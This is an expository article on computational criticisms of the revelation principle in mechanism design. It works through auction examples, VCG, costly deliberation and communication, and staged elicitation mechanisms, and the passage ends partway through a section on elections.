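# Computational Criticisms of the Revelation Principle, and Mechanisms That Leave the Computing to the Agents

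## What does the revelation principle say, and what does its proof take for granted?

Mechanism design is the study, in economics and computer science, of how to write rules for people, firms or programs that hold private information and pursue their own interests. Auctions are the standard example. A seller wants to know what each bidder is willing to pay, the bidders have reasons to hide this, and who gets the goods depends on the bidding rules. Elections and school admissions have the same problem, since voters and parents can also gain by misstating what they want.

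The revelation principle is the theorem that organises much of the field. It says that for any set of rules, if everyone plays well under them, a second set of rules gives the same outcome while asking each participant to report their private information only once and giving them no reason to lie. A designer who wants the best possible auction can therefore leave aside haggling, bluffing and multi-round bidding, and search only among rules that reward honesty. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't account for the effort of thinking, communicating or calculating. Some computer scientists have objected that this effort often determines which rules anyone can run, and have asked how much of the principle's practical advice still holds when it is taken into account.

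### One painting, several bidders

Suppose a seller has one painting and several people want it. In *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, a doctoral dissertation on the computing side of mechanism design, Conitzer (2006) calls each bidder an agent and the agent's private information its type. The party that runs the auction is the centre. Here the type is a single number, the agent's value for the painting, which is the most it would pay. Everyone may know that an agent's utility is its value minus the price if it wins and zero if it loses, but only the agent knows its value.

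A mechanism consists of the actions open to each agent and a rule that turns those actions into an outcome, including any payments. A strategy specifies what an agent will do for each type it might have. The designer wants to achieve a social choice function, which assigns an outcome to every combination of types. For example, the function might give a painting to whoever values it most. That function maximises social welfare, the sum of all agents' utilities (counting the seller's income as a utility, so that payments cancel out). A mechanism implements a social choice function if it has an equilibrium in which the agents' strategies produce the outcome that the function assigns to each combination of types.

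In a direct mechanism, each agent reports its whole type once, at the start. The lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* treat a bid as a report of value, and so classify sealed-bid auctions as direct mechanisms. Auctions with a rising price are not direct. A direct mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is an equilibrium. There are several kinds of equilibrium, and each gives a different kind of truthfulness.

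The most demanding is equilibrium in dominant strategies, where each agent has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, has such an equilibrium. The highest sealed bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Say Ann values the painting at 10. If the best rival bid is 7, she wants to win, because she would pay only 7. If it is 12, she wants to lose, because winning would mean paying 12. Bidding 10 gets her the outcome she wants in both cases. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she gains nothing by bidding less than 10 and does not need to consider the other bidders.

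Suppose the price rises in small steps until one bidder remains. The natural plan is to stay in until the price reaches one's value. If Ben, with a value of 10, follows this plan, Ann can have the painting for slightly more than 10, and she should take it exactly when her own value is higher. Her plan is therefore best whatever Ben's value is, provided that Ben follows his. Suppose instead that Ben will bid a huge amount if Ann bids in the opening round and give up at once if she waits. Ann would then do better to wait. Strategies form an ex post equilibrium when each is best for every combination of types, as long as the others follow theirs. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, calls such a strategy "type-dominant".

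A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires even less. Each agent's strategy need only be best on average, given the probabilities of the others' types and the strategies they follow. An agent may therefore regret its bid after seeing the others' bids.

### The first-price auction, done twice

In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. Bidding one's full value guarantees zero profit, so bidders bid less than their value, by an amount that depends on how rivals are likely to bid.

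Suppose Ann and Ben each draw a value uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and Ben bids half of his. His bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/2, so if Ann bids *b*, where *b* is at most 1/2, she wins with probability 2*b*. If her value is *v*, her expected profit is 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. So if Ben bids half his value, Ann should bid half of hers, and by symmetry the reverse holds too. Bidding half is therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but it is not honest reporting. Lecture slides by Shah include the exercise of finding the truthful mechanism that the revelation principle produces from this auction.

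The centre collects reported values, halves each one, and runs the first-price auction on the halves. Whoever reports the highest value wins and pays half of it. If Ben reports honestly and Ann reports *r*, she wins with probability *r* and pays *r*/2 when she wins, so her expected profit is *r*(*v* − *r*/2). This is largest at *r* = *v*. With a value of 0.8, for example, her expected profit is 0.32 if she reports truthfully and 0.30 if she reports 0.6 or 1. The centre now does the halving instead of the bidders, but the painting goes to the same person at the same price as before, and the seller still receives 1/3 on average.

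### The proof

The general argument is the same, with symbols in place of numbers, and two agents are enough to show it. Their types are *t*₁ and *t*₂, and their equilibrium strategies in the old mechanism are *s*₁ and *s*₂. That mechanism has outcome rule *g* and implements the social choice function *f*, so *g*(*s*₁(*t*₁), *s*₂(*t*₂)) = *f*(*t*₁, *t*₂). In a mechanism with several rounds, *s*₁(*t*₁) is agent 1's whole plan, including its reply to everything that might happen.

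The new mechanism takes reports *r*₁ and *r*₂ and announces the outcome *g*(*s*₁(*r*₁), *s*₂(*r*₂)). In other words, the centre plays the old mechanism on the agents' behalf. Suppose the old strategies were dominant. Then for agent 1, of type *t*₁, and for any actions *a*₁ and *a*₂,

*u*₁(*g*(*s*₁(*t*₁), *a*₂); *t*₁) ≥ *u*₁(*g*(*a*₁, *a*₂); *t*₁).

This holds for all actions, so it holds for *a*₁ = *s*₁(*r*₁) and *a*₂ = *s*₂(*r*₂), the actions that the centre would choose on hearing the reports *r*₁ and *r*₂. Substituting them gives

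*u*₁(*f*(*t*₁, *r*₂); *t*₁) ≥ *u*₁(*f*(*r*₁, *r*₂); *t*₁),

and this is the condition for honest reporting to be a dominant strategy in the new mechanism. A lie to the centre has one effect, which is to make the centre play the liar's hand badly.

The proof of the Bayes-Nash version replaces each side by its average over the other agent's type. In the old mechanism, agent 1 could not raise its average utility by switching from *s*₁(*t*₁) to any other action, including *s*₁(*r*₁), so it cannot gain on average by reporting *r*₁. This gives the weaker conclusion that honesty is best on average if the others are honest.

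The dominant-strategy proof needs less than it assumes. Agent 2's action appears in it only as *s*₂(*r*₂), which is what agent 2 would do in equilibrium if its type were *r*₂. An ex post equilibrium in the old mechanism is therefore enough to make honesty dominant in the new one, as long as each agent's utility does not depend on the other agents' types. In the new version of the rising-price auction, for example, the centre collects the values, raises the price on paper, strikes out each bidder at the value reported, and sells to the last one left at the price where the runner-up dropped out. This is the second-price auction, and it takes one round instead of many. Ben can no longer make the strange threats he could make in the open room, because the centre strikes him out at his reported value whatever the others do.

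*Mechanism Design*, an earlier chapter of Conitzer's dissertation, likens the construction to an interface layer around the old mechanism and compares it to eBay's proxy agents, which bid for a user up to a stated limit. The old mechanism may have several equilibria, and the construction preserves one that the designer picks. Conitzer gives an example of a first-price auction with three equilibria, in which each of two bidders has a value of 2 or 2.5 and may bid only 1 or 2. In two of the equilibria, both bidders always make the same bid and a coin toss decides the winner. In the third, the bidder with the higher value wins whenever the values differ. Each equilibrium yields its own truthful mechanism, and the construction doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium of any of them.

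Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves a converse, that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer judges each mechanism by her favourite equilibrium. The proof uses two agents who each want to do whatever the other does, so both being honest and both lying are equilibria. An indirect mechanism can make honesty the only equilibrium by offering an extra message that makes lying unattractive, but a direct mechanism has no spare message because it has exactly as many messages as types. If the designer can set payments freely, types are independent and values are private, Whitmeyer shows that a direct mechanism can come as close as one likes to the desired result with honesty as its unique equilibrium. Other known failures, also unrelated to computing, arise when the designer cannot commit to her own rules or when several designers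 compete for the same agents, as in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025). The principle can also fail when lies are costly or only some lies are possible, as Kephart (2017) explains in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*.

### Four jobs that cost nothing

The centre can play the old mechanism on the agents' behalf only if each agent knows its type and conveys it, and the centre knows the agents' strategies and can work out the result. The proof assumes that all of this takes no time or effort. The theorem guarantees that a truthful equivalent exists, but not that it is "simple, fast or computable" (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

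Working out one's own type can take a lot of computation. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, describe a haulage company bidding for one more delivery job. The job's value to the company is the difference between the cost of its best set of routes with the job and without it. The company has to find both sets of routes, and this kind of route planning is NP-complete.

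A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds solutions quickly on all instances. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would also give a fast method for all the others. Most researchers presume that none exists, though nobody has proved it. The definition concerns the worst case, so a haulier may still face an easy instance on a given Monday.

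Larson and Sandholm preserve the principle for agents like the haulier by counting everything an agent uses to think as part of its type, including its algorithms, its computing costs and the problem it has to solve. The usual proof then works. But the agents must report all of this to the centre, which needs enough computing power to do everyone's thinking. Larson and Sandholm consider this impractical and propose, as a requirement for sensible mechanisms, that the centre should not solve the agents' problems for them.

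Reporting a type can be burdensome even for an agent who knows it perfectly. For a painting the type is one number. A combinatorial auction sells several items at once to bidders who may value bundles as well as single items. For example, a landing slot may be worthless to an airline without a take-off slot to go with it. A complete type then lists a value for every bundle, and with 20 items there are 1,048,575 bundles. If sending a long message reduces the sender's payoff, honesty may stop being an equilibrium. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) illustrates this with a contrived game in which a player receives 1 for doing no computation and 0 otherwise, so no centre can get a truthful report from that player.

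The centre also has to find the strategies *s*₁ and *s*₂. In the first-price example it halves the reports because half is the equilibrium bid for two bidders and a uniform distribution. With *n* bidders the fraction is (*n* − 1)/*n*, and it changes with the distribution. So the centre has to know the distribution of types, which *Classic Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter on the standard theory, lists as a problem with the Bayes-Nash version. In the first-price auction itself, the seller doesn't need to know the distribution, because the bidders decide how far below their values to bid. The centre must also calculate the equilibrium, which can be hard in larger auctions.

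Finally, the proof takes for granted that the centre can compute the outcome. The best illustration of how much computing this can take is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to combinatorial auctions and many other settings. The centre asks for every agent's values, chooses the outcome that maximises the total reported value, and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others.

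Suppose an airport sells one landing slot and one take-off slot. Airline X needs both and values the pair at 10; either slot alone is worth nothing to it. Airline Y wants only the landing slot and values it at 7. Airline Z wants only the take-off slot and values it at 6. Y and Z win because their values total 13, while X values the pair at 10. Without Y, the highest total value the others could get is 10, by giving X the pair. With Y, the others get 6, which is Z's value, so Y pays 10 − 6 = 4. Likewise, Z pays 10 − 7 = 3, and X pays nothing.

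Honesty is a dominant strategy here for a reason that applies to any number of items. An agent's utility is its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus what the others could have had without the agent. The agent can't affect the last term. The centre maximises the sum of the first two if the agent reports truthfully, so misreporting can't lead the centre to an outcome that is better for the agent. For example, Y could report anything above 4 and would still pay 4. If it reported less than 4, it would lose a slot that gives it a profit of 3.

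With VCG, then, agents need not strategize and the centre need not guess about distributions. But the centre may have a lot to compute, because it must find the best allocation once with everybody present and then again with each winner removed. This is easy enough to do in one's head with two slots and three airlines. In general, though, deciding whether the bids in a combinatorial auction can yield at least a given total is NP-complete, so to run the best-known truthful mechanism, the centre may have to solve a series of problems for which no reliably fast method is known.

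### Agents who play well

The theorem's premise also assumes that agents play their equilibrium strategies. The inequalities in the proof compare outcomes under these strategies, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The new mechanism reproduces what the old one does in equilibrium. If real agents would not have found the old mechanism's equilibrium, the two mechanisms can produce different results.

The first-price auction gives a small example of this. Let Ann's value be 0.8 and Ben's 0.6. If both bid half their value, Ann wins and pays 0.4, and the truthful version gives the same result. Now suppose Ben has never learned to shade his bid and bids his full 0.6. He wins the first-price auction and pays 0.6. In the truthful version the centre halves his report for him, so Ann still wins and pays 0.4. Ben's mistake therefore changes who gets the painting and raises the seller's income by half, but only in the first-price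 auction. A seller who wants revenue would prefer that auction here, while a designer who wants the painting to go to whoever values it most would prefer the truthful version.

Conitzer writes that the principle "ceases to apply" once agents' rationality is bounded. The theorem remains true, but it is conditional, and agents who cannot find their best strategy do not satisfy its condition. The dispute is over how often real agents fail to satisfy it and what a designer should do in those cases.

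### The principle and its critics

Allan Gibbard formulated the principle for dominant strategies in 1973, in a paper on the manipulation of voting schemes. In 1979, Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin, and separately Roger Myerson, gave versions that include Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Hammond recalls that several people found the principle "more or less independently" in the 1970s, and complains that readers often misunderstand it. The principle gives a necessary condition for achieving a social choice function, but they treat the condition as fully sufficient, forgetting that a mechanism can have other equilibria.

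The revelation principle makes it easier to prove that no mechanism can do something, because one need only prove that no truthful direct mechanism can. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no mechanism can guarantee efficient trade between one buyer and one seller with private values, if both must take part willingly and no outsider adds or removes money. The principle allows such a result to cover every possible form of bargaining. It also makes good mechanisms easier to find. Kephart notes that a computer can find an optimal mechanism in polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed and the outcome may involve chance, because it searches only truthful mechanisms.

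None of this work depended on anyone running the truthful mechanism, which served as a device in proofs. That use is unobjectionable, but problems arise when designers read the principle as advice to build direct mechanisms. *Classic Mechanism Design* warns that, computationally, one must view the principle "with great suspicion", because a mechanism with several rounds can sometimes reach the same outcome with less information from the agents and less work for them.

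Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm named the objection in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004), a two-page paper for the ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce that criticises two parts of the advice. The first is that agents may as well report everything in a single step. They contrast this with staged mechanisms, in which the centre asks one question at a time and may be able to stop before it has asked for everything. The second is that the mechanism may as well be truthful. They describe a setting where a non-truthful mechanism leaves the centre with only easy computation and one agent with an NP-complete problem. Social welfare then equals that of the best truthful mechanism if the agent solves the problem, and exceeds it if the agent fails.

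## What does it cost to run a direct mechanism?

Working out a type, reporting it and computing the outcome can each be expensive, and the expense falls on different parties.

### Sending the report

Each agent has to report a value for every non-empty bundle of items. With *m* items there are 2^*m* − 1 such bundles, because each item is either in a bundle or out of it, so every extra item roughly doubles the list. With 20 items, a person reading out the 1,048,575 values at one per second would need about twelve days without a break, though a computer could send them in moments. With 40 items the list has more than a trillion values, which is too many for most computers as well, and the centre has to receive one such list from every agent.

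Many bidders can describe their preferences briefly. An airline that wants a landing slot and a take-off slot together, and nothing else, can say so in one line. The number of possible bundles matters for bidders whose values follow no simple pattern. For some of these bidders, no mechanism can find the best allocation without a very long exchange of messages.

Another drawback of full reports, Segal (2006) notes in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, is that others can exploit them. Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction and learns that Ann would pay 10. The seller can invent a rival bid of 9.90 and take nearly all her profit. In a rising-price auction, Ann would have stopped bidding when her last rival dropped out, and nobody would have learned her limit.

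### Finding out what to report

Agents also have to compute their own values. Larson and Sandholm describe a haulier that has to solve two routing problems to price one extra delivery. It may know its orders only on Friday evening and need a plan by Monday morning. If an auction offers 20 deliveries in any combination, a complete report requires solving one routing problem for each bundle and one more for the existing schedule, or 1,048,576 in all, which would take about two years at a minute each.

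Firms in this position can use algorithms that give a rough answer early and improve it for as long as they run. The firms stop the algorithms when greater accuracy is no longer worth the time, so even an honest firm reports only an estimate to the centre.

Bidders may have to investigate, rather than calculate, to learn their values. *Approximately Revenue-Maximizing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* (Celis, Karlin and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a woman who can buy a used car for $8,000. She thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between $5,000 and $10,000. Without an inspection, she should decline, because the expected value is only $7,500. With one, she can buy only if the value turns out to be above $8,000. This has a 40% chance of happening, and she would then gain $1,000 on average, so the inspection is worth $400 to her. In an auction, though, she must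 decide whether to hire a mechanic before she knows the price, and if a rival outbids her, she has wasted the fee.

Such costs can be large. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, cite press reports that a large technology company buying a start-up typically spends 20 to 40 per cent of the size of the deal on investigating the target.

Even an agent who knows its value has to work out that reporting it truthfully is in its interest. In the second-price auction, this means comparing cases, as we did to show why Ann should bid 10. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of how language models bid, identifies this comparison as the main mental demand of the sealed-bid format. When the price rises on a clock instead, a bidder only has to compare the current price with her value.

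### Choosing the winners

In a direct mechanism, the centre has to compute the outcome, which can be hard. Suppose each bidder in an auction wants one particular bundle of items and offers 1 for it. The most the centre can raise is then the largest number of bundles that can be chosen without any two sharing an item. Deciding whether a collection of sets contains *k* sets, no two of which overlap, is the set packing problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. A method that always chose the winners quickly would therefore also solve set packing quickly.

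This hardness depends on short bids. If every bidder lists a value for every bundle, the centre can find the best way to divide each set of items between two bidders, then add a third, and so on. Each new bidder takes about 3^*m* steps, because each item may be outside the set under consideration, with the new bidder, or with the earlier ones. For 20 items this is about 3.5 billion steps, which a computer can do easily. The method counts as quick because the number of steps grows more slowly than the square of the list's length, but that length doubles with every added item.

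VCG searches for the best allocation once with all the bidders and once more without each winner, so an auction with 50 winners requires 51 optimisations. If the centre stops each search early and accepts a good allocation instead of the best one, honesty may no longer be the best strategy.

### Agents who choose what to think about

Larson and Sandholm call an agent deliberative if it uses resources to think and so decides how much to think and about what. In their model, a strategy specifies whether the agent spends resources on a problem, acts in the mechanism, or does both at each step, depending on what it has computed and what it has seen others do. An agent may also work on a rival's valuation problem, which they call strategic deliberation. They had earlier found instances of this in equilibrium in every common auction they studied, including the second-price auction.

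They want a mechanism to have four properties:

- **Non-deliberative:** the centre leaves the agents to solve their own valuation problems.
- **Deliberation-proof:** in equilibrium, no agent spends resources on working out another's value.
- **Non-deceiving:** no agent sends a report that would convince the others that its true value is impossible. An agent with a value of 10 may reveal that its value is above 6, but may not claim that it is above 12.
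- **Sensitive:** each agent can change the outcome by some change of strategy.

Sensitivity excludes trivial solutions, such as having the centre draw the winner by lot. Nobody would then gain by lying or by studying a rival, but the item would often go to the wrong person.

Larson and Sandholm prove that no direct mechanism in which agents report values has all four properties in every situation. Their proof constructs a case in which an agent gains by investigating a rival. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two hauliers, North and South, compete for a contract in a second-price auction. North's value is 40 or 10, with equal chances, and North can work it out for almost nothing. South's value is 30 or 5, with equal chances. It costs South 4 to work out its own value but only 1 to work out North's. A firm can't use the contract unless it has worked out its own value.

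South can profit only if its value is 30 and North's is 10, which happens one time in four. It then wins, pays 10 and makes 20. If South computes its own value at once, it expects 20/4 − 4 = 1. If it computes North's value first, it spends 1, gives up if the answer is 40, and otherwise spends 4 for an even chance of making 20. Its expected profit is then −1 + ½(10 − 4) = 2, so South does best by computing North's value first. A truthful mechanism doesn't remove this motive, because South uses North's value to decide whether to compute its own, and would bid honestly once it had.

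A staged mechanism could give South this information without South having to compute it, but Larson and Sandholm argue that this fails too if the mechanism asks only about values, as ascending auctions do. Suppose an early stage lets South tell whether North's value is 40 or 10. If it is 40, South drops out without computing anything, and North gets the contract for nothing. So a North whose value is 10 has a reason to act as if it were 40. It would make 10 by pretending, but only 2.5 on average by playing honestly, since it would then win only when South's value is 5. If the early stages don't separate the two cases, South knows no more than it did in the sealed-bid auction and does the computing to find out North's value. The mechanism therefore cannot be both non-deceiving and deliberation-proof.

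The theorem covers all situations at once, so a particular market may still have a mechanism with all four properties, for instance if nobody can investigate a rival. The theorem also seems too broad as stated, because its proof relies on agents competing for the same thing. If a seller has two identical paintings and offers one to each of two buyers at a fixed price, each buyer's choice affects the outcome, but neither has any reason to study the other. *Informationally Simple Incentives* (Gleyze and Pernoud 2023) gives a more exact result. Apart from exceptional cases, a mechanism gives agents no incentive to learn about each other's preferences only if it satisfies a separability condition, which most mechanisms of economic interest do not satisfy.

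### Can the revelation principle be repaired?

Larson and Sandholm's version of the principle, in which an agent's type includes everything it uses to think, relies on a mediator that does the agent's thinking as well as its bidding. The mediator charges the agent what the thinking would have cost, which keeps the agent's utility the same as in the original mechanism, so the usual proof still works. But a centre that solves every haulier's routing problems violates the first of the four properties, which is one reason Larson and Sandholm call the resulting mechanism impractical.

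Thompson and Leyton-Brown's *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values* (2011) describes a version of the direct mechanism that leaves the thinking to the agents. The centre tells an agent what to investigate, the agent reports what it found, and the centre decides what to request next. Every mechanism with dominant strategies has a truthful equivalent of this kind. The equivalent may need several rounds, though, and the centre must know how each agent thinks and at what cost. Thompson and Leyton-Brown consider this impractical too, but they use it to prove a result about practical auctions. If agents can investigate only their own values, a seller who approaches bidders one at a time and makes each a single take-it-or-leave-it offer always gives them a dominant strategy. In some settings no other kind of auction does. The second-price auction loses its dominant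 strategy, because whether the car buyer should hire the mechanic depends on what the others will bid.

Kleinberg and colleagues show how much value can be lost when all bidders must investigate at the same time. Suppose 10,000 bidders each have a one in 1,000 chance of valuing an item at 1,000, and otherwise value it at zero. It costs a bidder 0.9 to learn their value, and they must learn it before using the item. If bidders investigate one at a time until somebody finds the high value, they make about 1,000 investigations on average, which cost 900 and leave a net gain of 100. If everyone must decide at once whether to investigate, the best number of investigators is about 105. They find a high value only one time in ten, and the expected net gain is about 5. As the cost of investigating approaches 1, the share of the one-at-a-time net gain that simultaneous bidding can achieve falls towards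 zero.

A staged form of VCG is efficient for this problem. Each bidder reports its costs and the whole probability distribution of its possible values, and the mechanism then tells bidders when to investigate. Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that anyone would use it. People find such distributions hard to state. Much of what bidders report also affects only their rivals' payments, so they have little reason to be accurate and may distort their reports to hurt or help a rival.

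They recommend the Dutch auction instead, in which the price falls until someone takes the item. A bidder can wait to investigate until the price is low enough to justify the cost. If an inspection costs the car buyer $100, that price is $9,000. She then has a one in five chance of finding that the car is worth more to her, with an average profit of $500 if it is, so her expected gain equals the cost of the inspection. Any equilibrium of the Dutch auction achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the highest possible welfare. Inspection costs make the Dutch auction differ from the sealed-bid first-price auction, because sealed bidders must decide whether to investigate before learning anything about the competition. Standard theory, which leaves these costs out, treats the two as the same game, since a bidder in either chooses a price at which to buy. Standard formats usually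 lose much less welfare than in the extreme example. When Kleinberg and colleagues fitted their model to start-up acquisitions and American timber auctions, these formats typically lost a few per cent.

More recent papers get positive results by restricting how bidders learn. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (Ozbek, 2025) studies an auction in which bidders register a plan of investigation, pay a fee, investigate, and then bid under VCG rules. If the seller can verify the investigations, the same mechanism maximises both welfare and revenue. *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning* (Ozbek, 2026) lets bidders keep their initial beliefs about the item private even when the seller controls the investigation. Giving the item to whoever values it most can then reduce the seller's revenue. The 2026 model rules out learning about rivals, and Ozbek doesn't invoke a revelation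 principle for arbitrary multi-round mechanisms, so the optimality result covers only two-stage direct mechanisms. Real sellers also proceed in stages. Ozbek cites the 2024 sale of the financial company AssetMark, where the five bidders chosen for the second round got access to a detailed data room.

*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) has a less favourable result for the first-price auction. In a model with normally distributed information, efficiency would require bidders to ignore the signals they could buy, so nobody would buy one. But when nobody buys a signal, a small amount of information is worth more than it costs, so the efficient outcome cannot be an equilibrium. The revelation principle is safer when the seller does the costly learning. In *Coarse Screening* (2026), the seller commits to the rules, hears the buyer's report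 and only then pays for information, and the usual reduction to direct mechanisms applies.

### When the message itself has a price

All these repairs assume that reporting costs nothing. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass drop this assumption by studying machine games, in which each player chooses a program instead of an action. Running a program on a given input has a cost, such as time or memory, and a player's utility depends on these costs as well as on what the programs do. For example, a player may get $2 for correctly deciding whether a large number is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer, or take $1 for not trying. In ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is, but in a machine game, the player should take the $1 once the computation costs more than the extra dollar.

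One counterexample to the revelation principle involves two players who each hold a string of *n* bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most *k* places. A player gets 1 if it correctly guesses which is the case and has sent fewer than *k* + 2 bits, and otherwise gets 0. Let *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10. If each player sends its first 11 bits to a mediator, the mediator can tell whether the strings are identical, because different strings agree in at most 10 places. Both players then guess correctly and get 1, the highest possible payoff, so this is an equilibrium. Ten bits would not be enough, since different strings may agree in exactly those ten places. A player that sends its whole type, all 1,000 bits, gets 0 whatever the mediator does. It would do better to send nothing and guess, so sending the whole type is never an equilibrium.

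The standard proof assumes that an agent's utility depends only on its type and the outcome, so the agent does equally well when the centre plays its old strategy for it. That premise is false when sending a message has a cost, and the theorem fails. Let *κ*(*x*) be the cost of sending message *x*. In the old mechanism, agent 1 gets its utility from the outcome minus *κ*(*s*₁(*t*₁)). In the direct mechanism the outcome is the same, but the agent incurs *κ*(*t*₁), the cost of describing its whole type, before the centre can play the strategy for it. The old equilibrium condition does not constrain this second cost.

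Halpern and Pass's penalty is artificial, since a player loses everything by sending a twelfth bit. A steady charge per bit can have the same effect. Suppose each bit lowers a player's payoff by 0.001 and the strings are equally likely to be the same or different. A player then gets 0.989 by sending 11 bits, nothing by sending all 1,000, and 0.5 on average by guessing without sending anything. But if the charge is only 0.0001 per bit, a full report leaves 0.9, and honesty can be an equilibrium again if the centre ignores incomplete reports. Each player is still about 0.1 worse off than with the short exchange. The counterexample therefore depends on how large message costs are compared with what is at stake. Halpern and Pass concede a related weakness, that their framework can justify almost any strategy if the alternatives are given high enough costs.

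Some versions of the principle survive particular kinds of cost. If lying is costly but honest reporting is free, the costly report can be treated as an action that the centre recommends, and *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) recovers the principle in a form that Myerson gave in 1982. If taking part is costly, a single round of reports may no longer be enough. *Revenue Maximization for Buyers with Costly Participation* (2021) modifies the principle so that the seller can, without losing revenue, consider only mechanisms that approach the buyers in turn and let each one either opt out or truthfully reveal its type.

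## How much can asking in stages save?

To run a second-price auction, the centre needs to know who has the highest value and what the runner-up's value is. It doesn't need the other bidders' exact values, but a direct mechanism collects them anyway.

Every direct mechanism has staged versions that can avoid this. The centre keeps the rule that turns types into outcomes but asks the agents small questions, such as whether a value is above 50, until the answers leave only one possible outcome. In *Preference elicitation/iterative mechanisms*, Conitzer calls the centre's plan for choosing questions an elicitation algorithm. The rising-price auction is one for the second-price auction, because each bidder answers a question about its value by staying in or dropping out. Agents can also learn something about each other from the questions, which can change their incentives, but the amount of communication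 is easiest to study if we assume everyone answers honestly.

### One item, four possible values

In an example from Segal, two agents each value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the centre wants to give it to whoever values it more. Stating one value takes 2 bits (yes-or-no answers), so two full reports take 4. If agent 1 reports its value and agent 2 then names the winner, 3 bits are enough.

It can also be done with 2 bits. Agent 1 says only whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). After "low", agent 2 takes the object unless its own value is 0. After "high", agent 2 takes it only if its own value is 3. The object never goes to the agent with the lower value. One bit is not enough, because only one agent would speak and the other's value could not affect who gets the object.

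These figures are for the worst case, and the average depends on which values are likely. If the price starts at 0 and the agents take turns to say "raise" or "stop", the process takes between 1 and 3 bits. When all four values are equally likely, the average is about 2.1 bits, slightly more than with the low-or-high question. But if each agent's value is 0 nine times in ten, the process usually ends after the first answer, and the average falls to about 1.1 bits.

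A centre that knows the probabilities can therefore have a computer choose the questions. Sandholm, Conitzer and Boutilier gave the first general-purpose methods for this in *Automated Design of Multistage Mechanisms* (2007). They represent the questions as a tree, in which each node is a question and each branch an answer. Given a direct mechanism and a tree, their method produces the most efficient staged version of the mechanism. To choose the tree, one algorithm builds it greedily and another uses dynamic programming to find the best one. They also show how to take the saving in questions into account when choosing the direct mechanism.

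Kress and Boutilier (2004), in *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions*, cite a result by Liad Blumrosen, Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal that limits how much asking in stages can save when a single item is for sale. A one-shot auction can match the welfare of an auction in which bidders reveal their values bit by bit, each hearing what the others have revealed, with only twice as much communication. Kress and Boutilier still see a use for stages when there are many bidders, because the centre can dismiss most of them after a rough answer and ask only the remaining few for more precise values. In their design, the centre announces a rising series of price levels, spaced to suit the likely values, and bidders say whether they are still interested.

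### When one answer makes the rest irrelevant

The saving can be far larger when one agent's answer determines which part of another agent's type matters. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) show that asking in several steps instead of one can reduce communication and computation from exponential to linear.

Suppose a surveyor knows *k* yes-or-no facts about a building site, which can combine in 2^*k* ways. For each combination, a client either wants to build or doesn't, and the centre wants to do what the client would want. In a direct mechanism, the client reports without knowing the facts, so the report needs one bit for every combination. The client can't shorten it. Any two different sets of preferences disagree about at least one combination, so if both led to the same report, the centre would make the wrong decision for one of them whenever that combination held.

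In a staged mechanism, the surveyor first announces the *k* facts, which takes *k* bits, and the client replies with a single bit. With 20 facts, the staged exchange takes 21 bits, while the client's full report takes 1,048,576. The centre also computes less, because it does not have to receive and store the table of preferences, and the client has to form only one preference instead of more than a million. The surveyor has to go first, because a client who spoke first would have to send the whole table.

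Asking in stages can reduce communication at most exponentially. If an exchange never takes more than *c* bits, there are at most 2^*c* − 1 points at which someone might have to speak. The agents could list in advance what they would say at each point and send the lists to the centre, which could then play out the exchange by itself, as it does in the proof of the revelation principle. For the 21-bit exchange, the lists would contain at most about two million bits.

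A similar saving is possible in hiring, which is a realistic case. Suppose hospitals and doctors want a stable matching, in which no hospital and doctor would both prefer each other to what they have. If a hospital can hire any group from 20 doctors, its full report would rank more than a million groups. In the deferred acceptance algorithm of David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, each doctor applies to their favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the group it likes best among its applicants, and the doctors it rejects apply to their next choice. A doctor applies to each hospital at most once, so five hospitals would handle at most 100 applications in total.

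Segal (2005) proves in *The Communication Requirements of Social Choice Rules and Supporting Budget Sets* that this algorithm uses close to the least possible communication, and exponentially less than full reports. The result requires that a hospital that would keep a doctor would still keep that doctor if some of the other applicants dropped out. If every hospital hires only one doctor, a full report is just a ranking of individual doctors. Asking in stages then saves little, because finding a stable matching takes about as much communication as full reports do.

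### Elections

Voting rules differ in how much of each ballot they need. Under the Bucklin rule, the centre counts first choices, then first and second choices together, then the top three, and so on, until some candidate is among the counted choices on more than half of the ballots. There are about 10^89 ways to rank 64 candidates, so a full ranking takes about 296 bits per voter.

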